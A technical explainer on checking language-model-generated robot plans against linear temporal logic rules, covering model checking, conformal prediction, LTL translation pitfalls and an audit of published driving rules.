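# Checking language-model robot plans against temporal-logic rules and estimating the probability that they comply

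## Plans, rules about time, and what a check can establish

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language needs a way to turn them into actions. In recent years, many researchers have used a large language model, a neural network trained on text, to do this. The language model reads a task such as "turn left" and writes a plan, either as a numbered list of steps or as a short program that calls the robot's own functions. This process does not ensure that the plan obeys traffic law or a warehouse's safety rules. Formal verification, a branch of computer science long used for safety-critical software, is one way to check. An engineer writes the rules in a logic with an exact meaning. Software turns the plan into a finite mathematical model, and a program called a model checker tests every possible behaviour of that model against the rules.

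The checker returns yes or no, but people who deploy robots often want a probability that the plan will comply. Published methods estimate the probability of different things, and this difference is usually unstated.

Suppose a robot vehicle is at a road crossing with a traffic light. It must wait for pedestrians, and it may turn left only on green. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-step plan for this kind of task: wait at the red light, wait for opposite cars, turn left at the green light. The plan seems sensible, but it omits pedestrians. Whether this matters depends on what else can happen at the crossing while the robot follows the plan, and a human reader quickly loses track of those possibilities.

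### Propositions, traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is either true or false at each step. Four are enough to describe the crossing: *pedestrian* (someone is in the robot's way), *green* (the light is green), *wait* and *turn_left* (what the robot is doing). A trace lists the set of propositions that are true at each step. In a five-step example, (1) the robot waits at a red light while a pedestrian crosses; (2) the road clears; (3) the light turns green but a second pedestrian steps out, and the robot keeps waiting; (4) the robot turns left; and (5) the job is over and none of the four propositions is true.

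Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, makes statements about such traces. It takes the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and adds operators for time. Every formula has a truth value at every step, and the value at the first step counts as the value for the whole trace. The definitions, as Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, set them out, come to this:

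- A proposition *p* is true at a step if *p* belongs to that step's set.
- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true one step later.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that one.
- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates *true* U φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ: no step from now on makes φ false.

This "until" is strong, meaning that ψ must hold at some point. The formula (¬turn_left) U green is true of the five-step trace because green first appears at step 3 and the robot does not turn left before then. If the light stayed red forever, the formula would be false even for a robot that never moved.

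These definitions assume that a trace goes on forever, which suits machines with no natural last step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), uses the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two rooms (G F office_1 ∧ G F office_2), stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. If a plan does finish, its last step is treated as repeating forever. Bhatt and colleagues do this by giving every plan a final "done" state that loops back to itself.

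With that convention, we can check the pedestrian rule, G(pedestrian → wait), against the trace one step at a time. An "if … then" statement counts as true when its "if" part is false, so steps without a pedestrian pass automatically. The last column shows the same check for a slightly different rule, G(pedestrian → X ¬turn_left), which forbids turning left on the step after a pedestrian appears.

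| Step | True at this step | pedestrian → wait | pedestrian → X ¬turn_left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian, wait | true | true |
| 2 | wait | true | true |
| 3 | green, pedestrian, wait | true | **false** |
| 4 | green, turn_left | true | true |
| 5, repeating | nothing | true | true |

Every entry in the third column is true, so the trace satisfies G(pedestrian → wait). The last column has one false entry, at step 3, where a pedestrian is present and the robot turns one step later. A single false entry makes a G formula false, so the same behaviour satisfies one plausible version of "wait for pedestrians" and violates another. The version with X suits a robot whose program reads a sensor at one step and acts on the reading at the next, while the version without X assumes that the robot sees a pedestrian and waits in the same step.

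### What a finite log can settle

A specification is a rule written as an LTL formula, and specifications differ in what it takes to detect a violation. If a recording of the robot's behaviour contains a step with a pedestrian and no waiting, the robot has violated G(pedestrian → wait), whatever it does afterwards. The recording up to and including that step is a bad prefix, a finite beginning whose every continuation violates the formula. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) defines a formula as expressing a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix.

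A recording of a million steps without a violation does not prove that the robot always follows the rule, because at step 1,000,001 a pedestrian may appear and the robot may drive on. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) makes the same point about software monitors that watch a running system. A monitor for a plain "always" rule can report a violation but can never report success.

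A response property has the form G(trigger → F reaction), meaning that each trigger is eventually followed by a reaction. At the crossing, G(green → F turn_left) means that whenever the light is green, the robot eventually turns left. The formula sets no deadline, so a recording in which the light is green for a thousand steps while the robot stays still does not establish a violation. A left turn at step 1,001 would satisfy the requirement for all thousand steps.

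Amjad and colleagues use a three-valued reading of LTL, in which a finite recording gets the verdict "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. The rule that every green light is eventually followed by a left turn gets "?" on every finite recording, however long, because the recording can always continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that violates it. If the robot turns left at every further step, every green light, past or future, gets its reaction and the formula holds. If the light stays green and the robot never turns left again, the formula fails. Bollig classifies the closely related formula G F p as non-monitorable because further observation never helps to decide it.

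Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, G(green → F≤30 turn_left). Here F≤30 means "within 30 steps" and is shorthand for an "or" over the present step and the next thirty. A log shows a violation as soon as a green step and the thirty steps after it have passed without a left turn.

Nine of the ten driving rules in the work of Bhatt and colleagues are safety properties, which a log can refute. Each is an "always" rule with no temporal operator other than "next" inside it. The tenth, F ¬wait, requires the robot to stop waiting at some point. A log can confirm this rule but never refute it. The list still needs it, because a plan that waits forever satisfies G(pedestrian → wait).

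### How a model checker reaches its verdict

A model checker works on a finite description of all the runs a plan could produce, so it can decide formulas that a log, which records only one run, cannot.

The check needs a model of the plan and a model of the environment. The plan model is a finite set of states with transitions between them, which an algorithm builds from the text or program that the language model wrote. The environment model describes how the world may change while the robot carries out the plan. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) uses the most permissive environment model possible, with one state for each combination of things the robot can sense and a transition from every state to every state, itself included. If the robot senses only whether a pedestrian is present, the model has two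 states and four transitions, and a pedestrian may appear or vanish at any step. With three such yes-or-no observations, it has eight states and 64 transitions.

The two models then take each step together. A state of the combined model is a pair, one state of the plan and one of the world. The combined model can move from one pair to another only if the world model allows its part of the move and the plan has a transition that matches what the robot senses. Each pair's label lists what is true in each of its two states, for instance {pedestrian, stop}. Every path through the pairs yields a trace, and the checker must determine whether all of these traces satisfy the specification. There are usually infinitely many traces, so it cannot check them one by one.

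The standard method, which Bollig describes, is to search for a trace that satisfies the *negation* of the specification. It uses a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite trace step by step and accepts it if some run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has such an automaton, which accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true.

Yang and colleagues check the rule G(pedestrian → X ¬move) for a wheeled outdoor robot, where *move* stands for their "publish velocity". Its negation is F(pedestrian ∧ X move), which means that at some point there is a pedestrian and the robot moves on the next step. Three states are enough for the automaton. It starts in a watching state, where it can stay for any number of steps. On a step with a pedestrian, it may switch to an alert state. If the robot moves on the next step, the automaton enters an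 accepting state and stays there permanently. If the robot does not move, that run of the automaton ends without being accepted.

The checker combines this automaton with the plan and the environment into a finite graph. It then searches the graph for a path from the start to a cycle that contains an accepting state. If it finds one, it prints the path as a counterexample. Otherwise, no behaviour of the model breaks the rule and the verdict is "true".

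Yang and colleagues ran this procedure on two programs for turning right at an intersection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote both from the same request with different random seeds. One program passed and the other failed. In the counterexample, the robot has stopped, another pedestrian arrives, and the program makes the robot drive without checking again. The new pedestrian's arrival moves the automaton to the alert state, and the next command completes the violation. When the researchers ran both programs on the robot, only the one that had failed the check drove with a pedestrian in view. This demonstration covers one robot and one rule, and it doesn't measure how often such errors occur. But road tests could easily miss this kind of flaw, because it appears only when a second pedestrian arrives at the right moment.

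A checker can refute a response property, though a log cannot, because the checker searches for a cycle. An infinite run through a finite graph must eventually revisit states, so if a violation exists, there is one that consists of a finite path followed by a loop. For a robot that waits at green forever, the path leads to the waiting state and the loop stays there. Bhatt and colleagues reproduce sample output in this form from NuSMV, a widely used model checker. The rule requires waiting on the step after any car or pedestrian appears. The trace shows a pedestrian at its second state and a left turn at its third, and a later line marks where the loop starts.

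A "true" verdict is strong because it comes from an exhaustive search. Manganaris and colleagues contrast this with falsification, in which engineers look for an input that makes the system fail. Finding one exposes a bug, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. However, a "true" verdict applies only to the model. Bollig warns that the choices in an abstract environment model often represent ignorance about the world, so the model may contain runs that could never happen. A counterexample in which a pedestrian appears and disappears at alternate steps may be one of these. Omitting things that can happen is a worse error. If the environment model has no proposition for cyclists, a "true" verdict gives no information about them.

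### Where a probability can come from

A model checker always returns the same verdict for the same plan model, environment model and formula, and a verdict of "true" does not mean "very probably true". A probability of compliance must therefore come from something outside the check that varies or is not yet known. Research on language-model plans has four such sources.

Language models sample their output, so the same request can produce different plans. The pass rate is the share of those plans that pass the check. In one of their tests, Yang and colleagues drew 20 plans per task. If 15 of the 20 passed, 0.75 would be a reasonable but rough estimate of the probability that the next plan from the same model for the same task will pass. The estimate would not apply to any of the 20 plans already checked, because each has already passed or failed.

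**Whether an unchecked plan would pass.** Sometimes the plan is fixed but nobody has run the checker on it. Bhatt and colleagues say checking is too slow for a robot that has to decide at a junction, because the computation grows linearly with the number of states in the plan model and exponentially with the number of propositions in the specifications. Their method, formal-methods-driven prediction (FMDP), checks a batch of plans in advance and uses the results to score a new plan on the spot. The new plan already either complies or doesn't, so a score of 0.9 expresses ignorance about which is true, and running the checker would replace it with 0 or 1.

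A robot whose plan has been verified to wait for pedestrians may still fail to wait for one its camera misses. Bhatt and colleagues show a street scene in which shadow and a partly hidden pedestrian make recognition unreliable. They score perception separately, using a lower bound on the probability that the robot identifies every object in an image correctly. Compliance also depends on chance events in the environment. Yang and colleagues' environment model allows a pedestrian to be present at any step but doesn't specify how often this happens, so it can be used to show that a violating run exists but not that it is rare.

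**Whether the plan or the formula matches the instruction.** A plan can obey every rule and still do something the user did not ask for. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' test scenes, the user asks to turn right at the stop sign, but the picture shows a red traffic light and no stop sign. Their fine-tuned model plans to wait for green and then turn right, which satisfies all ten rules. Checking the plan against those rules cannot establish whether the user misnamed the light or meant the next corner.

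The formula can also misrepresent the instruction, especially when a language model wrote it. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, present LIMP, a system that translates an instruction into an LTL formula and builds a plan that satisfies the formula by construction, so the plan needs no separate check. This guarantee doesn't cover errors in the translation, so LIMP turns the formula's task structure back into English, shows it to the user and accepts corrections. LIMP succeeded on 79 percent of instructions with complicated conditions of place and order, about twice the rate of the two language-model planners in the comparison. The rest failed even though the plans were correct by construction. Quartey and colleagues report that the main source of error in the part of the system that locates things was the vision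 model misclassifying objects.

Figures for different items on this list are not interchangeable, and they cannot simply be multiplied. Suppose a language model has a pass rate of 0.95 and a camera identifies everything correctly in 0.90 of scenes. The product, 0.855, is the probability that both go well only if the two kinds of failure are independent, and a dark, cluttered scene could easily cause both. Results from Bhatt and colleagues also suggest a link. When their robot took another picture of scenes it had recognised poorly, its uncertainty about the *plans* fell as well, by 35 percent in simulation and 10 percent on real driving scenes.

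### Conformal prediction

Several methods for assigning a probability to a robot's plan or perception use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a raw score of unknown quality into a statement with a chosen error rate. Bhatt and colleagues take it from a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Practitioners mostly use a variant called split conformal prediction. They train the model that produces the scores on one part of the data and use a separate part, the calibration set, to interpret those scores.

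The recipe starts from an error rate α that the user can accept, say 0.1, and a calibration set of n past cases, each with an input x and a known right answer y. The user picks a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when the answer y fits the input x badly. For an image classifier a common choice is 1 minus the confidence that the classifier gives to label y. The next step is to compute this score for every calibration case, using the right answer each time, and to sort the n results from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where

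k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean "round up". For a new input x, the prediction set contains every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q. The guarantee is that this set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the prediction set for a new image contains every label to which the classifier gives a confidence of at least 0.30. If the classifier gives 0.55 to "pedestrian", 0.33 to "lamp post" and 0.12 to "cyclist", the set is {pedestrian, lamp post}, and a cautious robot waits. The 90 percent applies to the whole set and does not mean that "pedestrian" is right with probability 0.9. Estimating the probability that one label or one plan is right requires a further argument.

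The proof requires the n calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Bhatt and colleagues assume the stronger condition that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new case's score equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is 90/100 in the example. The choice of k makes this probability at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the sets are then large and unhelpful.

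A calibration set can be too small for the guarantee to be useful. With nine cases and α = 0.05, the cutoff would be the tenth smallest of nine scores, which does not exist, so only a set containing every possible answer meets the guarantee. At least 19 cases are needed to exclude any answers with a 95 percent guarantee, and at least 99 cases with a 99 percent guarantee.

Coverage of 1 − α is an average over both the calibration sets that the user might have collected and new cases of every kind. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, with continuous scores and independent draws, the long-run coverage from a particular calibration set varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also differ between kinds of cases. Suppose nine crossings in ten are in daylight, where the prediction sets contain the right answer 95 percent of the time, and one in ten is at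 night, where they contain it only 45 percent of the time. Overall coverage is then 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90, which matches the guarantee even though the sets miss the right answer in 55 percent of night crossings.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet in robotics. Successive frames from one drive resemble each other more than they resemble frames from the next street. Crossings in a simulator may differ from crossings in a city. An update to the language model changes the scores it gives its own plans. In each case, the new input no longer comes from the same pool as the calibration set, so the proof does not apply to it.

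## Writing the rules as formulas

Most rules for robots take one of a few common forms, which researchers have collected in catalogues. Dwyer and colleagues published a well-known catalogue for software in 1999, and *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) covers robots. Each entry in the robot catalogue pairs a recurring problem with a template formula and describes the template's purpose, known uses and relation to other patterns. The templates are written in LTL and in CTL, a logic for statements about branching futures. An engineer chooses a template and fills in the propositions. Choosing is the harder step because an English rule often fits two or three templates.

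### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

In *SELP*, a 2025 conference paper, Wu, Xiong and colleagues give a drone a list of rooms to visit and five constraints on the visits. The table below shows three of the constraints. The parking lot example comes from *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* by Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026).

| Pattern | Template | Robot rule |
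|---|---|---|
| Absence | G ¬p | Never enter parking lot 2. |
| Precedence | ¬p W q | Don't visit the black room before the orange room. |
| Immediate reaction | G(p → X q) | After the black room, go to the cyan or the white room in the next step. |
| Response | G(p → F q) | After the red room, visit the green room and the black room at some later point. |

W is the "weak until": p W q is true if p U q is true or if p stays true forever.

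A prohibition can end under a precedence rule but not under an absence rule. If an engineer writes the black-room constraint as the absence rule G ¬black, the drone is never allowed to enter the black room. Its task includes that room, so no plan can complete the task without breaking the rule.

Using the strong U in place of W is a less visible mistake. Wu and colleagues write the constraint as (¬black) U orange, which also requires the drone to reach the orange room eventually. This is harmless in their task, which includes the orange room anyway. If the orange room were optional and its door locked, no plan could satisfy the formula. Schön and colleagues use the same operator for a robot that, whenever it is at street 5, must "stay out of parking lot 2 until you reach house 4". Their formula, G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)), requires the robot to reach house 4 once it has been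 at street 5, although the instruction only restricts where it may go before then.

Confusing the two reaction patterns can be dangerous. If F replaces X in G(pedestrian → X wait), a robot can drive past the pedestrian, wait at a red light ten minutes later and still comply. Using X instead of F makes a reasonable rule impossible to satisfy. G(low_battery → X at_dock) fails for every robot whose battery can run low more than one step away from the dock. The meaning of X also depends on what counts as a step. In the drone task a step is one room visit, but in a program that reads its sensors ten times a second, a step may last a tenth of a second, which is too short for any drone to get from the black room to the white room.

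### An audit of ten driving rules

Bhatt and colleagues wrote their ten driving rules by hand.

| No. | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G(red light → ¬move forward) | absence of a combination |
| 2 | G(pedestrian → wait) | reaction in the same step |
| 3 | G(¬stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light → move forward) | reaction in the same step |
| 4 | G(green light ∧ ¬pedestrian → X ¬wait) | immediate reaction |
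| 5 | G(stop sign ∧ ¬car ∧ ¬pedestrian → X ¬wait) | immediate reaction |
| 6 | G(opposite car → ¬turn left) | absence of a combination |
| 7 | G(red light → ¬turn left) | absence of a combination |
| 8 | F ¬wait | must happen at least once |
| 9 | G(wait ∨ move forward ∨ turn left ∨ turn right) | must hold at every step |
| 10 | G(green light ∧ opposite car → wait ∨ move forward ∨ turn right) | reaction in the same step |

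The list has no precedence rule, so no rule requires the vehicle to stop at a stop sign. Rule 5 only limits how long it may wait there. A plan that drives past a stop sign without stopping on an empty road satisfies all ten formulas.

Rule 10 is redundant. Rule 9 requires the vehicle to always perform one of four actions, and rule 6 forbids turning left when a car is coming, which leaves exactly the three actions that rule 10 permits. One of them is waiting, so rule 10 was presumably meant to let a vehicle wait at a green light for oncoming traffic, but rule 4 prevents this. If the light is green and there is no pedestrian, the vehicle must not be waiting one step later, so a vehicle that pauses in the junction for two steps before turning left breaks rule 4.

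Rule 9 also conflicts with how Bhatt and colleagues model a plan. The first state of each plan model lists only the objects in the camera image, and no proposition is true in the final "done" state. Neither state contains an action, so every plan violates rule 9 as written. Many plans passed in their experiments, so the checks must have treated these states differently. In the NuSMV code they print as an example, a single variable always holds one of the four actions, so rule 9 is always true.

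That variable also limits the vehicle to one action at a time, which brings two of the rules into conflict. When a pedestrian steps onto a road with no stop sign or traffic light, "pedestrian → wait" requires the vehicle to stop, while "no stop sign and no traffic light → move forward" requires it to drive on, so it must break one of the rules. The formulas themselves are compatible, because LTL allows *wait* and *move forward* to be true in the same step.

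Two more conflicts don't depend on that assumption. If the light is green and the road is clear, rule 4 forbids waiting on the next step, but rule 2 requires waiting if a pedestrian appears on that step. Rule 5 conflicts with rule 2 in the same way at a stop sign. In an environment model that allows a pedestrian to appear at any step, no plan can satisfy all ten rules.

### Testing whether rules can hold together

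A set of formulas is jointly satisfiable if at least one trace makes all of them true. To test this with a model checker, the engineer joins the rules with ∧, negates the result and checks it against a model that allows every possible trace. If the verdict is "true", no trace satisfies all the rules. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, which is a trace that satisfies them all.

Bhatt and colleagues' rules pass this test, even with an added formula that permits only one action per step. A vehicle satisfies all of the formulas if it drives forward forever under a green light, with no pedestrian or other car in sight. That single trace is enough to pass the test, even though no pedestrian ever appears in it.

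To expose the conflict, the engineer must add the situation that triggers it as another requirement, F(pedestrian ∧ ¬stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light), and test again. This time no trace satisfies all the requirements. Eight of the ten rules have a trigger, which gives 28 pairs to test. Making both triggers true at once will miss conflicts that need a delay between them, such as the one between rules 2 and 4, which appears only if the pedestrian arrives one step after the green light.

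A stronger property, realisability, requires that the robot be able to comply no matter what the environment does. The ten driving rules are not realisable, because the vehicle doesn't control who walks onto the road.

The list can be repaired by writing the exceptions into the formulas. Rule 3 needs "and no pedestrian" in its condition, and probably "and no car ahead", because it currently requires the vehicle to move forward even when the lane is blocked. Rule 4 can become G(green light ∧ ¬pedestrian → X(¬wait ∨ pedestrian ∨ opposite car)). Without such repairs, any plan that meets one of these situations fails the check, and the failure counts against the language model that wrote it.

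### Translating English with a language model

Few people who give instructions to robots can write LTL, so researchers have built tools that translate natural language into it. Most studies count a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both.

Schön and colleagues turn the pattern catalogues into a questionnaire. A small text classifier reads the instruction and answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which place that is. A program then fills in the templates with the answers. The output is always a well-formed formula, but it can be correct only if the questionnaire covers the intended rule. For nested rules, they use a second version that chooses the formula's symbols level by level. They compared their translators with 25 language models small enough to run locally, on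 three benchmarks, and report that theirs were at least as accurate as the best of these models. On a benchmark about a mining rover, the most accurate fine-tuned language model made 3.6 times as many errors as their translator.

SELP chooses a formula for each command by voting. A language model writes 20 explanations and paraphrases of the command, and a fine-tuned translator samples 10 formulas for each, 200 in all. Software sorts these into groups of equivalent formulas, and SELP uses a formula from the largest group. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, the command is that B must be the next step after A. Two of the three formulas shown contain G(A → X B). The vote discards the third, F(A ∧ F B), which requires visits to A and later to B but allows any number of steps in between.

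| Test set | Correct without voting | Correct with voting |
|---|---|---|
| OSM (crowdsourced commands) | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Cleanup World (crowdsourced commands) | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| DroneNav (generated) | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| TabletopManip (generated) | 87.4% | 95.2% |

The translator used for these figures is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, a small open model from 2023. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that is right more than half the time can reach high confidence through a majority vote. This requires the errors to be largely independent, which they are not when all 200 samples come from one model translating one command. If the model usually translates "until" as the strong U, the majority vote will produce the same mistake. Voting does remove random errors, which the table suggests were a large share of the total.

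The two generated test sets also avoid the ambiguity of real commands. A program wrote the formulas first and a language model then put them into English, so each command has one intended formula. Accuracy also doesn't necessarily carry over to longer commands. Lang2LTL, an earlier translator retrained on the same base model, scored 94.0 percent on OSM but 10.8 percent on DroneNav.

SELP uses the winning formula to constrain the planner. Whenever the planning model proposes a step that would make the formula impossible to satisfy, the software sets that step's probability to zero and the model samples again. On 500 test tasks, this raised the share of plans that obeyed the specification from 80.8 to 95.2 percent for drones and from 69.6 to 93.6 percent for a robot arm. The filter enforces whichever formula won the vote, so it can't correct a bad translation.

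### A second model as the author of the rule

If the same model writes both the plan and the formula, it can misread the instruction the same way in both, and the plan will pass the check. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, separate the two jobs for a farm robot. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission, and another writes the LTL formula. Before the check, they share only the number of tasks they have found, because the researchers noticed that sharing even trivial information introduced bias. Software then generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5, from a different company, checks whether these runs match the original instruction. A model checker compares the mission with the formula only after GPT-5 approves. Errors at any stage go back to the responsible model, with up to ten retries per mission.

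Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if the models agreed, the mission passed the check and the result matched the user's intent, so the 90 percent success rate is not a measure of translation accuracy. A mission with nested if-else conditions succeeded in all five attempts when the prompt gave explicit quantities, but in only two of five when it used vaguer terms. One weakness of requiring the models to agree is that two instances of the same model are likely to interpret a mission in similar ways.

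Zuzuárregui and Carpin's formulas again show the difference between patterns. Their example for "go to the northernmost tree, then take a temperature reading" uses X ("next") to require the reading directly after the move. If the robot had to turn around between the two, it would violate the formula, even though a farmer would have no reason to object. The formulas also use a restricted form of LTL that excludes "always", so they can't include a rule such as G in_field, which requires the robot to stay in the field. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet, and the robot would have had to leave the field to plant it. What appears to be the same mission was scored as five successes out of five. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such a system also needs constraints that apply to every mission.

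### Checking a new formula against fixed rules

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, a system that compares each new formula with a base safety rule. It uses a language-inclusion check, which tests whether every trace that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the rule. If a trace satisfies the formula but violates the rule, one language model explains this counterexample and another revises the formula.

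Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 50 driving instructions that a language model had generated. Only one of the 50 initial translations complied with the base rule. After revision, the system produced 36 formulas, in six rounds on average, and gave no output for the other 14 instructions. None of the 36 violated the rule, because the system releases only formulas that pass. The researchers judged 88 percent of the output consistent with the instructions.

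A formula can pass an inclusion check and still be flawed. A contradictory formula has no satisfying traces, so it passes against any rule, and the check should therefore be paired with a satisfiability test. Repeated revision can also add clauses that rule nothing out. The final formula in Li and colleagues' worked example includes a clause requiring that the car either drive straight for 200 metres at some point or never do so, which is true of every trace.

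The base rule in that example has a more serious defect. As printed, it has the form G φ → G ψ, where φ is a condition on a car that turns right or drives straight for 500 metres, and ψ is true when the car is driving straight for a kilometre and is at its destination. If a car never turns right and never drives the 500 metres, G φ is true, so the rule requires the car to be at its destination, and driving straight for a kilometre, at every step of the trace. The final formula doesn't imply the rule as printed, because a trace in which the car does nothing satisfies the formula, given one proposition about where the destination lies, but breaks the rule. Either the published formulas differ from those that the tools compared or something went wrong in the conversion. Joining the translated task and the safety rules with ∧ is a simpler way to get the same guarantee. The combined formula implies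 every rule by construction, and a satisfiability test shows whether the task is compatible with them.

### Conformal guarantees for a translation

Two methods use conformal prediction to quantify the risk that a particular translation is wrong, which none of these safeguards does. The two methods provide different guarantees.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates an instruction into a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, the system samples a language model several times for the next operator or proposition and uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence. Calibration on past instructions turns these frequencies into a set of plausible answers. If the set has one member, the system adds it to the formula. If it has several, a second language model produces its own set, and the system keeps the answers that both sets contain. If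 more than one is left, the user chooses. If none is left, or the user sees that the right answer is missing, the translation stops.

The finished formula is guaranteed to match the instruction with probability at least 1 − α, on average over instructions from the same source as the calibration set. The method assumes that the user, when asked, picks the right symbol for a half-finished formula. In the experiments, the system reached success rates of about 99 percent on new instructions, with user intervention as low as 0.378 percent. The second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5 to 4 percent.

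The other method never asks anyone. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, take a finished formula from any translator and either accept or withhold it. Their score combines two signals. A language model turns the formula back into English and another rates how well the result agrees with the instruction. The translator also produces five versions, and the score gets worse the more they disagree. Calibration uses instructions whose correct formulas are known, and sets the loosest score threshold τ for which

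(number of wrong formulas accepted at τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 200 calibration cases and a risk budget α of 0.10, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas. If even the best-scoring group of formulas contains more than 19 wrong ones, the system withholds every formula.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to translate instructions into LTL, with twenty worked examples in the prompt. By the benchmark's standard, it mistranslated 65 percent of the instructions with at most two propositions and 50 percent of the longer ones. No budget below 0.184 was achievable for the short instructions, so the system accepted none of them at α = 0.10. About 95 percent of the errors in that group were in the operators or their nesting, which are what distinguish one pattern from another.

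These error rates are surprising next to SELP's, because GPT-5.2 is far newer and larger than CodeLlama. The benchmark probably explains part of the difference. A small model fine-tuned on it has an error rate of about 2 percent, which suggests that much of the task is learning the benchmark's conventions. The data also contain 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator can match every reference.

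Wang and colleagues' guarantee limits the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong, but not the error rate among accepted formulas, which is what a user who receives one wants to know. In their experiments with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time intervals, the system accepted 34.7 percent of translations when the limit, α, was 0.10. If the risk reached that limit, 0.10/0.347, or about 29 percent, of the accepted formulas were wrong. When the researchers broke exchangeability by calibrating on instructions of one length and testing on another, the risk exceeded α in all six combinations. A filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions before translation brought the risk back under α in four of them.

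### Can people read the formulas?

As a last check, a person usually reads and approves the formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) presents what it calls the first study of how people misunderstand LTL. The study tested learners and researchers in four rounds over two years, with written surveys in the first three and participants explaining their reasoning aloud in the last. Participants translated between LTL and English and related formulas to traces. The trace tasks help show whether someone has misunderstood what an operator means or only had trouble with the notation.

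The study found several misconceptions about LTL among people who worked with it or were learning it. These were serious enough that the researchers address their findings to tool builders and designers of new specification languages as well as to teachers. A farmer or warehouse manager who has to approve a formula is unlikely to do better than the participants did.

A reviewer can judge sample runs like those Zuzuárregui and Carpin generate without reading the formula, and their system can show the runs to a person instead of to GPT-5. But runs that satisfy a formula show only what it permits, and a handful of them may all look sensible even if the formula is far too weak. A run in which the robot stops for every pedestrian satisfies both G(pedestrian → X wait) and G(pedestrian → F wait), so it can't help anyone choose between them. A model checker can search for a run that satisfies one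 candidate and violates the other. Here it might return one in which the robot drives past a pedestrian and waits five steps later, which a reviewer can reject without knowing any logic.

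## Turning a plan into a model that can be checked

Software that converts an English plan into a plan model has to fill in details that the English leaves out. "Wait for opposite cars" sets no time limit, and the plan doesn't specify whether the robot checks the light again before it turns. Conversion methods fill these gaps differently, so the same plan can pass a rule under one method and fail it under another.

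### One state per step

Bhatt and colleagues convert a plan written as a numbered list into a Kripke structure, a finite graph in which each state is labeled with the propositions that are true in it. Their algorithm takes as input the text of the plan, the propositions the rules use, and the objects the robot's camera has detected.

1. A parser reduces each sentence to its verbs and nouns.
2. The algorithm creates an initial state, whose label contains every detected object that is also a proposition.
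3. It adds one state per phrase, whose label contains the propositions that the phrase mentions, and links each state to the next.
4. It adds a final "done" state with an empty label and a transition back to itself.

Their worked example is the left-turn plan: wait at the red light, wait for opposite cars, turn left at the green light. The camera sees a car and a truck, but "truck" is not one of the propositions. The result is a chain with a single trace:

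{car} → {wait, red light} → {wait, car} → {turn left, green light} → { } → { } → …

No pedestrian appears in this trace, because neither the picture nor the plan contains one. The "if" part of G(pedestrian → wait) is therefore false at every step, so the plan passes the rule. Logicians call this a vacuous pass.

The chain has no separate model of the world. The light is green in the fourth state only because the plan's third step mentions a green light. Waiting always takes exactly one step, so even the one-line plan "Wait" satisfies F ¬wait, the rule against waiting forever.

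A plan that mentions pedestrians can break a rule that a plan omitting them would pass. One of Bhatt and colleagues' sample plans ends with "Turn right if there are no pedestrians." The published algorithm has no step for "if" or "no". Read literally, it puts both *turn right* and *pedestrian* in the same label, which breaks the rule. The software used in the experiments may handle negation better. Bhatt and colleagues also put sample plans in the prompt to restrict the language model's sentence structure and vocabulary.

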